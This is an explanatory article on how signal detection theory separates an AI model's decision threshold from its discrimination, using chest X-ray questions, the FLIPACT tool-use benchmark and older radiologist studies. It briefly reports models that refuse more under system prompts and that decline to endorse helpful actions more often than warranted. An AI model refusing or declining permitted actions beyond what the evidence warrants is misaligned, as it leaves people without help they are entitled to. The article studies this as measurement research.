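# How question wording shifts an AI model's decision threshold in classification and judgment tasks

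## What is a decision threshold, and how does it differ from the ability to tell cases apart?

Vision-language models are AI systems that write answers to questions about images. Researchers often test them on medical images with yes-or-no questions, nearly all of which can be worded in more than one way. Suppose one of these models reads 200 chest X-rays, 100 from patients with pneumonia and 100 from patients without it. It is asked about each X-ray twice, first "Is pneumonia present?" and then "Is pneumonia absent?" If its answers are consistent, it will say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other for every X-ray. If it gives the same answer to both, it has reported pneumonia under one wording and ruled it out under the other.

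The new wording may have made the model worse at telling X-rays with pneumonia from X-rays without it. Or the model may separate them just as well as before, but need more or less evidence before it reports pneumonia. The ability to separate the cases is called *discrimination*, and the amount of evidence needed before reporting is called the *decision threshold*, or *criterion*. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, has a separate measure for each.

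It matters whether the threshold or the ability to tell cases apart has changed, because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. Usually this happens because the inspectors become more reluctant to call an item faulty, not because they see less well. A remedy for that reluctance would not help inspectors whose eyesight had worsened. Similarly, if a model's threshold has shifted, its users may only need to move it back, but that would do little for a model that can no longer tell the X-rays apart.

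### From answers to rates

The *finding* is whatever the reader is looking for, here pneumonia. A *presence question* is one whose "yes" asserts the finding, and an *absence question* is one whose "yes" denies it. Comparing the two requires *recoding*: a "yes" to the presence question and a "no" to the absence question both count as "finding reported", and the other two answers count as "finding not reported". (Recoding takes for granted that the model answered the question as meant. A model may also lean towards the word "yes" whatever it stands for, or answer as though the question contained no negation, and neither of those is a threshold in the present sense.)

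Each recoded answer is then one of four outcomes. When the patient has pneumonia, reporting it is a hit and not reporting it is a miss. When the patient does not have pneumonia, reporting it is a false alarm and not reporting it is a correct rejection. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of cases with the finding in which the model reports it. The *false-alarm rate*, FA, is the share of cases without the finding in which the model reports it. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA, so H and FA determine all four rates.

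Medical papers call H "sensitivity" and 1 − FA "specificity". Psychologists use "sensitivity" to mean discrimination. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, a study of mammogram readers, avoids the word to prevent confusion between the two meanings.

An evaluator needs both rates. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) imagines a memory test that contains only faces the participant has already seen. A participant who answers "yes" to all 25 faces scores 100%, whether their memory of them is excellent or nonexistent. Wixted says this mistake is still surprisingly common. A pneumonia test that included no healthy patients would have the same flaw.

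### A cut through overlapping evidence

The theory assumes that each X-ray gives the reader some amount of evidence for the finding, which we can picture as a position on a line from weak to strong. X-rays with pneumonia fall closer to the strong end on average, but they overlap with X-rays without it, because some pneumonias are faint and some other things look like pneumonia. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, gives an example from the deserts of the southwestern United States, where a fungal infection called Valley Fever leaves white spots on the lung much as cancer does.

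The threshold is the point on that line above which the reader reports the finding. H is therefore the part of the with-finding distribution above the threshold, and FA is the part of the without-finding distribution above it. Both rates rise when the threshold is lowered and fall when it is raised, so moving it cannot produce more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this requires the distributions to overlap less.

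Krupinski writes that radiologists who move to Arizona at first call nearly everything cancer, and that their false alarms drop after some months. That drop alone could mean either that they raised their threshold for calling something cancer or that they got better at telling cancer from other conditions. If they had only raised their threshold, they would also miss more real cancers. Krupinski's explanation is that they learned which features distinguish Valley Fever from cancer, which would let them reduce false alarms without missing more cancers.

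The form of the "evidence" depends on who or what is judging the case. Some medical tests produce a number that anyone can see, so the threshold is an explicit cut-off. With an image, the evidence is an impression in the radiologist's head. A language model's evidence is easier to inspect than that impression. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the average log-probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. For a yes-or-no question, the obvious candidate is the *yes-no margin*, the model's log-odds of "yes" against "no" before it answers. Cacioli describes the mapping from signal detection theory to models as functional rather than literal. He uses the theory to separate the components of performance and does not claim that a model weighs evidence as a person does.

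### The two formulas

The simplest version of the theory, the *equal-variance model*, assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. The distance between their peaks, d' (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination. Positions are measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the peaks, so the peak for X-rays without pneumonia is at −d'/2, the peak for X-rays with pneumonia is at +d'/2, and the threshold is at c.

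Calculating these positions from observed rates requires the function z. For a given proportion, z gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

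Now, the share of the with-finding distribution that lies above c equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d'/2 − c. Hence z(H) = d'/2 − c. The same reasoning for the other distribution gives z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtract the second equation from the first and c drops out. Add them and d' drops out. What remains is

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

A d' of 0 means that the reader cannot tell the cases apart. A c of 0 puts the threshold at the midpoint, where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. A reader with a positive c is reluctant to report the finding, and one with a negative c reports it readily. The two measures are cleanly separate only when the distributions have equal widths; otherwise, d' can change as the threshold moves.

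A hit or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite z-score. One common fix, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of cases of each kind before computing the rates.

In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) calculated d' and c for six examiners who judged the same 149 salivary gland growths as benign or malignant. Their d' ranged from 0.83 to 2.52. Four examiners had a positive c, meaning they leaned against calling a growth malignant, and two had a negative c, meaning they leaned towards it. Those two also had the lowest d', so their false alarms came from both a lower threshold and a weaker ability to tell the growths apart. For several examiners, however, the confidence interval for c included zero, so it is uncertain which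 way they leaned.

### One model, two thresholds

Return to the 200 X-rays, and suppose that the wording moves the threshold and nothing else. Under both questions d' is 1.5. Under one of them c is +0.5, and under the other it is −0.5. (The figures are invented, and it makes no difference here which question goes with which.)

With c at +0.5, z(H) is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, a hit rate of about 60%, and z(FA) is −0.75 − 0.5 = −1.25, a false-alarm rate of about 11%. With c at −0.5, z(H) is 1.25 and z(FA) is −0.25, so the hit rate is about 89% and the false-alarm rate is about 40%.

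| | c = +0.5 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (d') | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 89% |
| False-alarm rate | 11% | 40% |
| Accuracy when half the cases have pneumonia | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy when a tenth have pneumonia | 86% | 63% |

The model's ability to tell the X-rays apart is the same in both columns. Hit rates alone would suggest that it reads them far better at the lower threshold, and false alarms alone would suggest the opposite.

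The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold runs through every possible value. It starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the reader reports nothing, and ends in the upper right, where the reader reports everything. The pair of rates that a reader shows under given instructions is an *operating point*. In the example, the two wordings produce two operating points on the same curve. If the second wording had made the reader worse at telling sick chests from healthy ones, its point would lie on a lower curve, closer to the diagonal on which reports are as frequent for healthy chests as for sick ones.

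The area under the curve, or *AUC*, summarizes discrimination across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a perfect reader. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gives stronger evidence of pneumonia than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. In the equal-variance model, the difference in evidence between two such X-rays has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns positions back into proportions. For a d' of 1.5, the AUC is about 0.86 under either wording.

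Yes-or-no answers give only one point per reader, too few to draw a curve. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) describes the usual solution, in which the reader rates each image on a five-step scale from almost definitely negative to almost definitely positive. The analyst first counts only the top rating as a positive answer, then the top two, and so on, and each cutoff gives another point on the curve. In a simulated example from the paper, the strictest cutoff gave 44% hits and 2% false alarms, and the loosest gave 90% hits and 50% false alarms.

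Metz adds that the curve does not depend on how common the disease is, but does depend on which cases of it are in the test set. Advanced disease is easier to spot than early disease, so a set with many advanced cases gives a higher curve. Anyone comparing two wordings should therefore use the same images for both.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the reader gets right, is the figure that most people reach for first. It is a weighted average:

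accuracy = H × prevalence + (1 − FA) × (1 − prevalence)

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that have the finding. When it is one half, accuracy is about 75% in both columns of the table, because the misses at one threshold match the false alarms at the other. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would see no effect of wording, even though the number of X-rays in which the model reports pneumonia rises from about 70 to about 130 out of 200.

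If a tenth of the cases have pneumonia instead, as might happen in a clinic where most patients are healthy, the stricter threshold produces about 40 misses and 95 false alarms in 1,000 X-rays, and the laxer one about 11 misses and 361 false alarms. Accuracy is about 86% with the stricter threshold and 63% with the laxer one. The model treats each kind of X-ray as it did before, and only the mix of cases has changed. Even the 86% is lower than the 90% a model would score by never reporting pneumonia. Metz makes the same point with a disease that 5% of patients have. A physician who ignores the evidence and always calls the disease absent is right 95% of the time.

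A drop in accuracy alone does not show whether the model's threshold or its ability to tell cases apart has changed. Suppose a tenth of the cases in a set have pneumonia, and accuracy falls from 86% to 63% when the question changes. The threshold may have dropped from +0.5 to −0.5 while d' stayed at 1.5, making the model more likely to report pneumonia. Or the threshold may have stayed at the midpoint while d' fell from 2.2 to about 0.65, meaning the model lost most of its ability to detect pneumonia. To tell which happened, an evaluator needs separate rates for cases with and without pneumonia. The hit rate rises from 60% to 89% if the threshold moved, but falls from 86% to 63% if discrimination got worse.

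Two tests can be equally accurate yet differ in both their threshold and their ability to tell cases apart. Metz gives a hypothetical example of two tests used on the same 1,200 patients, 200 of whom are ill. Test A catches 140 of the ill patients and raises 100 false alarms, while test B catches 80 and raises 40. Both are right 87% of the time. Under the equal-variance formulas, test A has a d' (ability to tell cases apart) of about 1.8 and a c (threshold) of about 0.4, while test B has a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.0. Metz is more cautious, because he has one operating point per test and doesn't assume a shape for the ROC curve. He allows that both points might lie on the same curve, and he would measure the curves to find out.

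Wixted argues that every measure that reduces a hit rate and a false-alarm rate to one number implies some theory of how the evidence works, and that people who use percent correct leave their theory unstated. He compares two people on a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%. Signal detection theory gives both a d' of about 2 and attributes the whole difference to the threshold. This conclusion depends on the equal-variance assumption, but that assumption is explicit and can be tested with ratings.

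### Where the method came from

Signal detection theory grew out of military electronics. According to Acoustics Today (2021), it began in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. Two younger colleagues, David Green and John Swets, built this work into a general theory. Nickerson (2017) recalls in *John A. Swets (1928–2016)* that their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, was for many years required reading for anyone who studied the senses.

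Soon after the Second World War, researchers compared four imaging techniques to find the best one for tuberculosis screening. According to Krupinski, the readers disagreed so much, with one another and with their own earlier readings, that no technique could be judged the best. L. H. Garland raised such disagreements in his 1949 presidential address to the Radiological Society of North America. Stanislaw and Todorov write that his colleagues found the disagreements disturbing and mysterious until they learned that differing thresholds were partly responsible. Two radiologists could see much the same thing in a film but differ in how suspicious they had to be before reporting it.

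Lee Lusted brought ROC analysis into medicine in the 1960s. He valued the curve as a way to separate how detectable a signal is from everything else that goes into a decision. Swets later reviewed the medical studies that followed and recommended the curve as a measure of diagnostic accuracy free of judgmental bias. Metz taught the method to a generation of imaging researchers.

Researchers now apply the same formulas to language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated an unsafe request as the finding and a refusal as the report. They found that the standing instructions given to 13 models mostly made them more likely to refuse, rather than better at recognising unsafe requests. Cacioli had predicted that temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, would move only the threshold,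 but it also changed how well the models told cases apart. The AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest temperature and the highest, while the share of correct answers fell, in one model from 59% to 34%.

An intervention that seems to change only a model's threshold may do something else, and one expected to improve its ability to tell cases apart may only make it more cautious. Rewording a question is also an intervention. If a model gives inconsistent answers to "Is pneumonia present?" and "Is pneumonia absent?", the rewording may have changed its ability to tell cases apart, its threshold, or both.

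## What can change when a question asks about absence instead of presence?

A model that answers "yes" to both "Is pneumonia present?" and "Is pneumonia absent?" has contradicted itself, and there are three possible explanations. It may require a different amount of evidence when asked about absence (a *moved threshold*). It may favour the word "yes" regardless of what "yes" means in the question (an *answer-word preference*). Or it may have missed the negation and answered the presence question again (a *polarity error*). An answer-word preference is easy to mistake for a moved threshold, and a polarity error is easy to mistake for a reduced ability to discriminate between cases with and without pneumonia.

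### Which pairs of questions can be recoded

Recoding every answer as "finding reported" or "finding not reported" gives each wording its own hit rate, false-alarm rate, d' and c. A consistent model has the same values under both wordings. But recoding works only if the questions are exact opposites, so that for every X-ray the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. "Is this scan normal?" and "Is pneumonia present?" are not opposites, because the right answer to both is "no" when a scan shows only an abnormality other than pneumonia. In a large public collection from the Radiological Society of North America, radiologists sorted chest X-rays into three groups. *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs* counts 9,790 normal images, 7,106 with opacities suspicious for pneumonia, and 12,788 with some other abnormality.

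Suppose a reader who never makes a mistake answers both questions about every image in the collection, and an evaluator recodes "not normal" as "pneumonia reported". The reader then has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 57%, and seems to contradict itself on 43% of the images. These results come from the recoding, not from the reader's decision threshold. The smaller release that *Validation of expert system enhanced deep learning algorithm for automated screening* describes has the same problem, with 11,821 of its 26,684 images in the in-between group.

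Grammar can also make recoding unreliable. If someone asks "Is there no pneumonia?", a "no" could mean "no, there is none" or "no, that's wrong, there is some". To measure how often this matters, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models in six languages about up to 105 short moral stories. They classified each reply twice, once by its opening "yes" or "no" under a fixed rule and once by what the whole sentence asserted. The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

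Even within English, the meaning of "yes" depended on how the question was phrased. A "yes" to "Don't you think...?" nearly always affirmed the positive statement, but a "yes" to "Do you not agree...?" or "Do you not oppose...?" did so only about a fifth of the time. A question about absence should therefore use an ordinary opposite, such as "absent", instead of negating the verb with "not".

### Separating a threshold from a preference for "no"

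Let x be the strength of the evidence for pneumonia in one X-ray, t the model's threshold for that evidence, and b the strength of its preference for answering "no", all in the same units. A negative b means a preference for "yes".

Asked whether pneumonia is present, the model says "yes" when x − t is greater than b. The evidence has to clear the threshold and also outweigh the pull towards "no", so the model reports pneumonia when x is above t + b. Asked whether pneumonia is absent, it says "yes" when t − x is greater than b. Otherwise it says "no", which now counts as reporting pneumonia, so it reports pneumonia when x is above t − b. Hence

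c (presence question) = t + b

c (absence question, recoded) = t − b

Half the sum of the two c values is t, and half their difference is b.

In the invented example of 200 X-rays, the model had c values of +0.5 and −0.5. If +0.5 belongs to the presence question, then t is 0 and b is 0.5. The model's evidence threshold is in the middle, and its bias toward "no" accounts for the whole difference between the wordings. If the two values were +0.9 and +0.3 instead, t would be 0.6 and b would be 0.3, so the model would have both a higher evidence threshold for reporting pneumonia and a bias toward "no". In both cases, d' is the same for the two questions because a bias toward one answer shifts z(H) and z(FA) by the same amount.

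Such preferences are common. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a tendency to agree and instead found that models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes-or-no questions with multiple-choice questions that tested the same knowledge, and concluded that the bias depends more on the form of the negative answer than on its content. Huang and two colleagues calculated half-sums and half-differences much like those above, but from answer shares instead of c values. On plain questions, they found that models affirmed a judgment about 22 percentage points less often when the question named that judgment than when it named the opposite. They caution that the half-sums and half-differences are working measures that don't cleanly separate judgment from bias.

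### What one pair of questions cannot reveal

The algebra assumes that t is the same under both wordings, which is a strong assumption when the aim is to find out whether wording moves the threshold. Suppose the threshold is t₁ for the presence question and t₂ for the absence question. Half the sum of the two c values is then the average of t₁ and t₂, which is still a sensible summary. But half the difference is b + (t₁ − t₂)/2. A preference for "no" and a higher threshold for the presence question can produce the same value, so more data from the same two questions cannot separate them.

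Evidence from people suggests that this could happen. Mill and O'Connor, in *Question format shifts bias away from the emphasised response*, studied memory tests in which participants judge whether they have seen an item before. Asking "old?" produced fewer "old" responses, although research on leading questions had suggested it would produce more. They propose that people try to be accurate about whatever the question emphasizes, so they want better evidence before calling an item old when asked "old?" and before calling it new when asked "new?". That would be a real change of threshold, but the formulas above would record it as a preference for "no".

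Separating these possibilities requires varying one feature of the question at a time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) did this with twenty moral dilemmas and ten models. The study swapped "approve" for "oppose", reversed the order in which the prompt listed "yes" and "no", and in other trials replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, showed a bias of −0.91, where the largest possible magnitude is 1. Of that, −0.70 was associated with the word "no" and −0.21 with the option's position in the list.

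GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased (−0.08) when it answered "yes" or "no". But with neutral labels, it favored the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever label stood for it. So a b close to zero from a single pair of questions does not show that the answer format had no influence.

### Why polarity errors look like lost ability

A model that misses the negation in "Is pneumonia absent?" says "yes" when it sees pneumonia. Recoding turns that "yes" into "not reported", so the recoded answer is the reverse of what the model would have said to the presence question. If a share r of answers goes wrong in this way, regardless of the case, the hit rate becomes

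H′ = (1 − r)H + r(1 − H)

and the false-alarm rate changes by the same formula. Take a model with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, a d' of about 1.68, and let it reverse 30% of its answers. Its hit rate is now 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, and its false-alarm rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%. These give a d' of about 0.61. The model appears to have lost almost two thirds of its ability to tell the X-rays apart, although it sees in them exactly what it saw before. At r = 0.5 the measured d' is zero, and beyond that it is negative.

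In this example, c stays at 0 only because it started there. If the earlier model, with a d' of 1.5 and a c of +0.5, reverses 30% of its answers to the absence question only, its d' for that question falls to about 0.5 and its c to about 0.15. With c values of +0.5 and +0.15, the formulas for t and b give a preference for "no" of about 0.17 that the model does not have. An evaluator should therefore rule out polarity errors before calculating t and b.

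A polarity error can reverse a model's answer even for the most obvious pneumonia in the set, which helps distinguish it from a shifted threshold or a preference for a word. Those mostly affect X-rays whose evidence is near the threshold. Huang saw this pattern in his moral dilemmas, where the wording changed a model's answers when it was close to undecided but hardly affected them when it strongly favored one option.

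In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) tested four small open models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options and write no text. Across seven sets of yes-or-no questions, negating the question took every model's recoded accuracy from above chance to below it by about the same margin. This is almost exactly what would happen if the model returned the same probability as before and only the correct answer changed. Accuracy well below chance shows that the models still had the information but attached it to the wrong answer, whereas a d' near zero would have suggested that they were guessing.

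Other models handle negation well, at least in simple sentences. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), Qwen3-8B was almost perfectly accurate on 4,000 prompts that paired an affirmative or negative assumption with an affirmative or negative claim about the same event.

Images seem to be harder. *NegT2IBench* (2026) had vision-language models check whether generated pictures fit statements about what they should not contain. When the question was in positive form, the best model's agreement with human annotators was 60.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the question was negative, every model did worse, scoring from 2.3 to 43.5. Polarity errors would explain such a drop, but a strong preference for one answer word could also contribute.

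### FLIPACT, a test with a fixed scale of evidence

X-rays aren't labeled with a measure of how much evidence of pneumonia they contain, so the c that an evaluator calculates is relative to the cases in the test. A c of 0.5 on one set of cases may not mean the same as 0.5 on another. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this with FLIPACT, a test in which a rule calculates the evidence for every question.

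The questions are about tools. Each describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. The finding is that the tool would help, and a "yes" reports it. The rule gives the state of the room a whole number v, with the goal at 0, and the tool a number m for how far it moves that state and in which direction. The evidence score is the number of steps by which the tool brings the room closer to the goal:

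ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is "yes" if the score is above zero. A very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so the score is +2. In a dangerously wet room, at +3, the same humidifier scores −2. The answer depends on the state of the room, so a model cannot do well just by knowing what a humidifier is for.

Language models annotated what each tool does, and the rule did the rest. The test has 1,880 questions, and the answer to half of them is "yes". A simple classifier that saw only the wording of the questions did no better than chance.

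For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "yes" answers at each evidence score:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures how sharply the model distinguishes helpful from unhelpful actions, and is analogous to d'. The crossing point τ is the score at which the curve reaches one half, and is analogous to c. A positive τ means the model outputs "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

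The tests covered 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Discrimination mostly rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter version. It also correlated with d' on three of four other tests of when a model should act. The threshold, τ, varied less regularly. Among the 21 models that answered without reasoning first and had a well-determined τ, 18 were reluctant to endorse the tool. Two releases of Mistral-Small with the same number of parameters had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

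#### Reluctance to act, or a liking for "no"?

The authors then asked 16 of the models three reversed questions: whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether using it is a mistake. After recoding, they split each model's τ into a threshold and a preference for "no", as with t and b above. Four of the models show how different the results were. The reversed τ here is t − b, averaged over the three reversed wordings.

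| Model | τ, "wise choice" | τ, reversed | Threshold (t) | Preference for "no" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | −2.72 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Qwen3.5-9B mostly answers "no" to both the ordinary and the reversed questions, so the ordinary wording alone makes it seem less favorable to using the tool than phi-4. With its preference for "no" removed, its threshold is close to the rule's boundary. The same is true of GLM-4-32B and two other Qwen3.5 models. These four models answered "yes" to only 15–20% of the ordinary questions and, with one exception, to 9–26% of the reversed ones, although "yes" was the correct answer to half of the questions in each set. In contrast, phi-4 rarely calls using the tool wise and usually calls it a mistake, so it tends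 to judge against the tool under both wordings.

The other twelve models stayed reluctant once the preference was removed, but only seven of them were reluctant under all three reversed wordings. For the remaining five, at least one wording either reversed the result or gave a curve too flat to use.

The split also assumes that t does not depend on the wording. A model that requires strong evidence before calling anything either wise or a mistake would produce the same pattern of results as Qwen3.5-9B. Dong and colleagues have a useful check on this, but from only one model. JEV, a commercial model, returns the probability that a statement is true, so it has no answer word to prefer. Its b was −0.20 ± 0.24, so the reversed wording did not create a spurious preference. JEV was also reluctant to act, with a τ of +1.35.

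#### The sign of the evidence and not its size

For the median model, the share of "yes" answers is 13–17% at evidence scores from −3 to −1, jumps to 40% at 0, and stays between 43% and 52% from +1 to +3. If the model compared the amount of evidence with a threshold, the share should climb steadily instead. Models respond to whether a tool pushes in the right direction and hardly at all to how much it helps. The jump comes at 0 rather than +1 because every question with a score of 0 involves a tool that slightly overshoots the goal, and models accept those tools about as often as helpful ones.

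This makes τ harder to interpret. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reaches one half, so τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. The paper uses only τ's sign and the order in which it ranks the models. Qwen3-14B's τ of +2.62 means that the model often answers "no" to helpful actions of every size, not that it needs 2.62 steps of improvement before it answers "yes". The questions may be part of the cause, since they convey the size of a problem only through the words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously", and leave the model to infer the strength of the tool.

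### Moving the threshold on purpose

If the threshold and discrimination are separate, it should be possible to change one without the other. Dong and colleagues first tried *steering*, adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it runs. They found the pattern by comparing the activations that preceded the model's "yes" and "no" answers on FLIPACT, then applied it on When2Call, a test of whether a model should call a software tool. All five models in the main experiment became more likely to call the tool. In Mistral-Small-24B, c fell from +0.39 to −0.13 and the share of calls rose from 37% to 55%, while accuracy dropped by about three points.

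The steering results are weaker evidence of unchanged discrimination than they may seem, because the analysis included only steering strengths that kept d', the measure of discrimination, within 25% of its original value. In a larger group of 16 models, only 11 moved significantly towards acting, and only four of those also passed all the checks against random patterns and other known patterns.

*Distillation* then built the change into the weights. An unsteered copy of a model was trained to reproduce the steered version's answers on half of the FLIPACT questions, then tested on the other half.

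| Model | τ before | τ after | a before | a after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The threshold moved in all four models, though the change in gemma-3-12b just missed the study's cutoff for significance. Discrimination did not change significantly in any of them, but equivalence tests for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B were inconclusive about whether it stayed constant. Other benchmarks give stronger evidence that it did. On the five where AUC could be calculated, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value for every model, while c moved towards acting.

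Accuracy generally rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and fell or held steady where it had been too ready. The largest loss, about ten points, was for Mistral-Small-24B on a test where it already caught nearly every case that called for action. By contrast, training the same models on the correct answers sharply improved discrimination and raised accuracy on FLIPACT by 17 to 24 points. That training also brought τ close to zero.

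Testing the distilled models on the reversed questions helped show whether distillation had changed their evidence threshold or their preference for a word. A model that had become readier to act should endorse the tool more often under either wording, whereas one that had only come to prefer "yes" should endorse it less often under the reversed wording, where "yes" means rejecting the tool. In gemma-3-12b, endorsements rose by 9 percentage points on the ordinary questions and fell by 11 on the reversed ones, which almost entirely reflects a preference for "yes". In Qwen3-8B, they rose by 30 points and fell by 11. All four models showed the same pattern, so most of the apparent change in threshold on FLIPACT was a change in answer-word preference.

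Part of the shift was more than a preference for the word "yes". Further copies of Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b were trained to imitate a model whose only change was an artificial boost to "yes", then compared with the distilled models on two tests where "yes" was not an available answer. The distilled models shifted further towards acting on both tests. But the copy of Qwen3-8B that had learned only to favor "yes" still made half to three quarters of the same shift. Learning to prefer the word had apparently made it readier to act in general, so the two effects may not be fully separate inside a model, even though the algebra separates them.

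These results all come from one question template about everyday physical problems, and no people were tested on it. A model's FLIPACT threshold (τ) is also a poor predictor of its threshold (c) on other benchmarks. Across 18 models, the correlation between τ and c was −0.01 on When2Call and close to zero on two other benchmarks. On a fourth it was 0.51, but that depended on three models.

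## What did studies of human radiologists show about instructions, expectations and thresholds?

Decades ago, radiology researchers had readers interpret the same films twice under different conditions. In some experiments, they changed how many cases in the set were abnormal (*actual prevalence*). In others, they changed only how many the readers believed were abnormal (*stated prevalence*, or a hint that implied it). In a few, they changed what they asked the reader to look for (a *directed question*). Only directed questions are a matter of wording, but the prevalence experiments are still useful because they show how far an expert's threshold can move while the image stays the same, and whether discrimination also changes.

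### When the question names the finding

The most detailed data on directed questions come from two series of experiments that Swensson ran with Samuel Hessel and Peter Herman, which he describes in *A two-stage detection model applied to skilled visual search by radiologists* (1980). In a 1977 paper, the three had asked whether radiologists miss abnormalities because their search fails or because they are too strict about what they report.

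In the first series, eight radiologists read 27 chest films. The films contained 47 subtle but important abnormalities and 82 harmless features that the researchers picked because they looked abnormal. In *free search*, the radiologists reported everything abnormal they found, and in *focused search* they did the same within marked areas. In the *non-search* task, the researchers pointed to each of the 129 features, named the abnormality it might be, and asked for a verdict. This task is the closest of the three to asking "Is pneumonia present?"

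Free and focused search gave similar ROC curves. Under focused search, the radiologists reported more real abnormalities and more lookalikes at each level of confidence, so the operating point shifted without a change in discrimination. The non-search task, which showed them exactly where to look and what to look for, gave a clearly lower curve for all eight radiologists, meaning they were worse at telling real abnormalities from lookalikes.

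This is an odd result, and part of it comes from how the scoring works. A reader who searches a film and never notices a lookalike gets credit for rejecting it, whereas the non-search task forces a judgment on every one. Swensson thinks that this unnoticed rejection is a large part of a radiologist's skill. In his model a feature must first be salient enough to catch the eye, X > C, and must then look abnormal enough on inspection, Y > R. The reader reports it only if both hold, so

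hit rate = P(X > C and Y > R), over the real abnormalities

and the false-alarm rate is the same probability over the lookalikes. In one version that fits the data, the first stage has a d' of 2.0 and lets through about 77% of the abnormalities but only 11% of the lookalikes. A direct question skips that stage and loses the benefit of it.

The model has two thresholds, R and C, but only R is a decision threshold in the sense used so far. An ROC curve drawn from confidence ratings shows the effect of varying R. If an instruction changes C instead, the whole curve moves, and an analyst who doesn't know about C will conclude that discrimination has changed.

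Swensson used this to explain his second series. Six radiologists read 48 chest films with and without a simulated lung nodule, and the researchers also scored 222 places on the films where normal anatomy resembled one. In the initial free search, the radiologists reported all abnormalities, and 48 other films were mixed in to hide the interest in nodules. In another task, nodule search, they reported only nodules and tried not to miss any. According to Swensson's fitted points, they reported about 54% of the nodules and 2.6% of the lookalikes in free search, and about 64% and 11.5% in nodule search. Under the equal-variance formulas, c fell from 0.93 to 0.43 and d' fell from 2.05 to 1.55, so naming the target seems to have made the radiologists readier to report and also worse at telling nodules from lookalikes.

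Swensson thought they had only relaxed C. But he drew the first-stage curve through those two points, so the points can't be used to test it, and the model fitted the confidence ratings in the nodule task poorly. The instruction to avoid misses changed along with the named target, and either change could have lowered the threshold.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986), in *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave readers prompts that named a category of abnormality. Readers detected the abnormality better with a correct prompt than with none, and they made very few false positives when the prompt was plausible but wrong. A prompt that merely lowered the threshold should have produced false alarms in the films it didn't fit, so Berbaum and colleagues concluded that it had improved perception. In Swensson's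 nodule task, however, readers knew what to look for and still did worse, so the two studies can't be reconciled by saying that knowing what to look for helps and having the search done for you hurts. That explanation does fit Swensson's non-search task.

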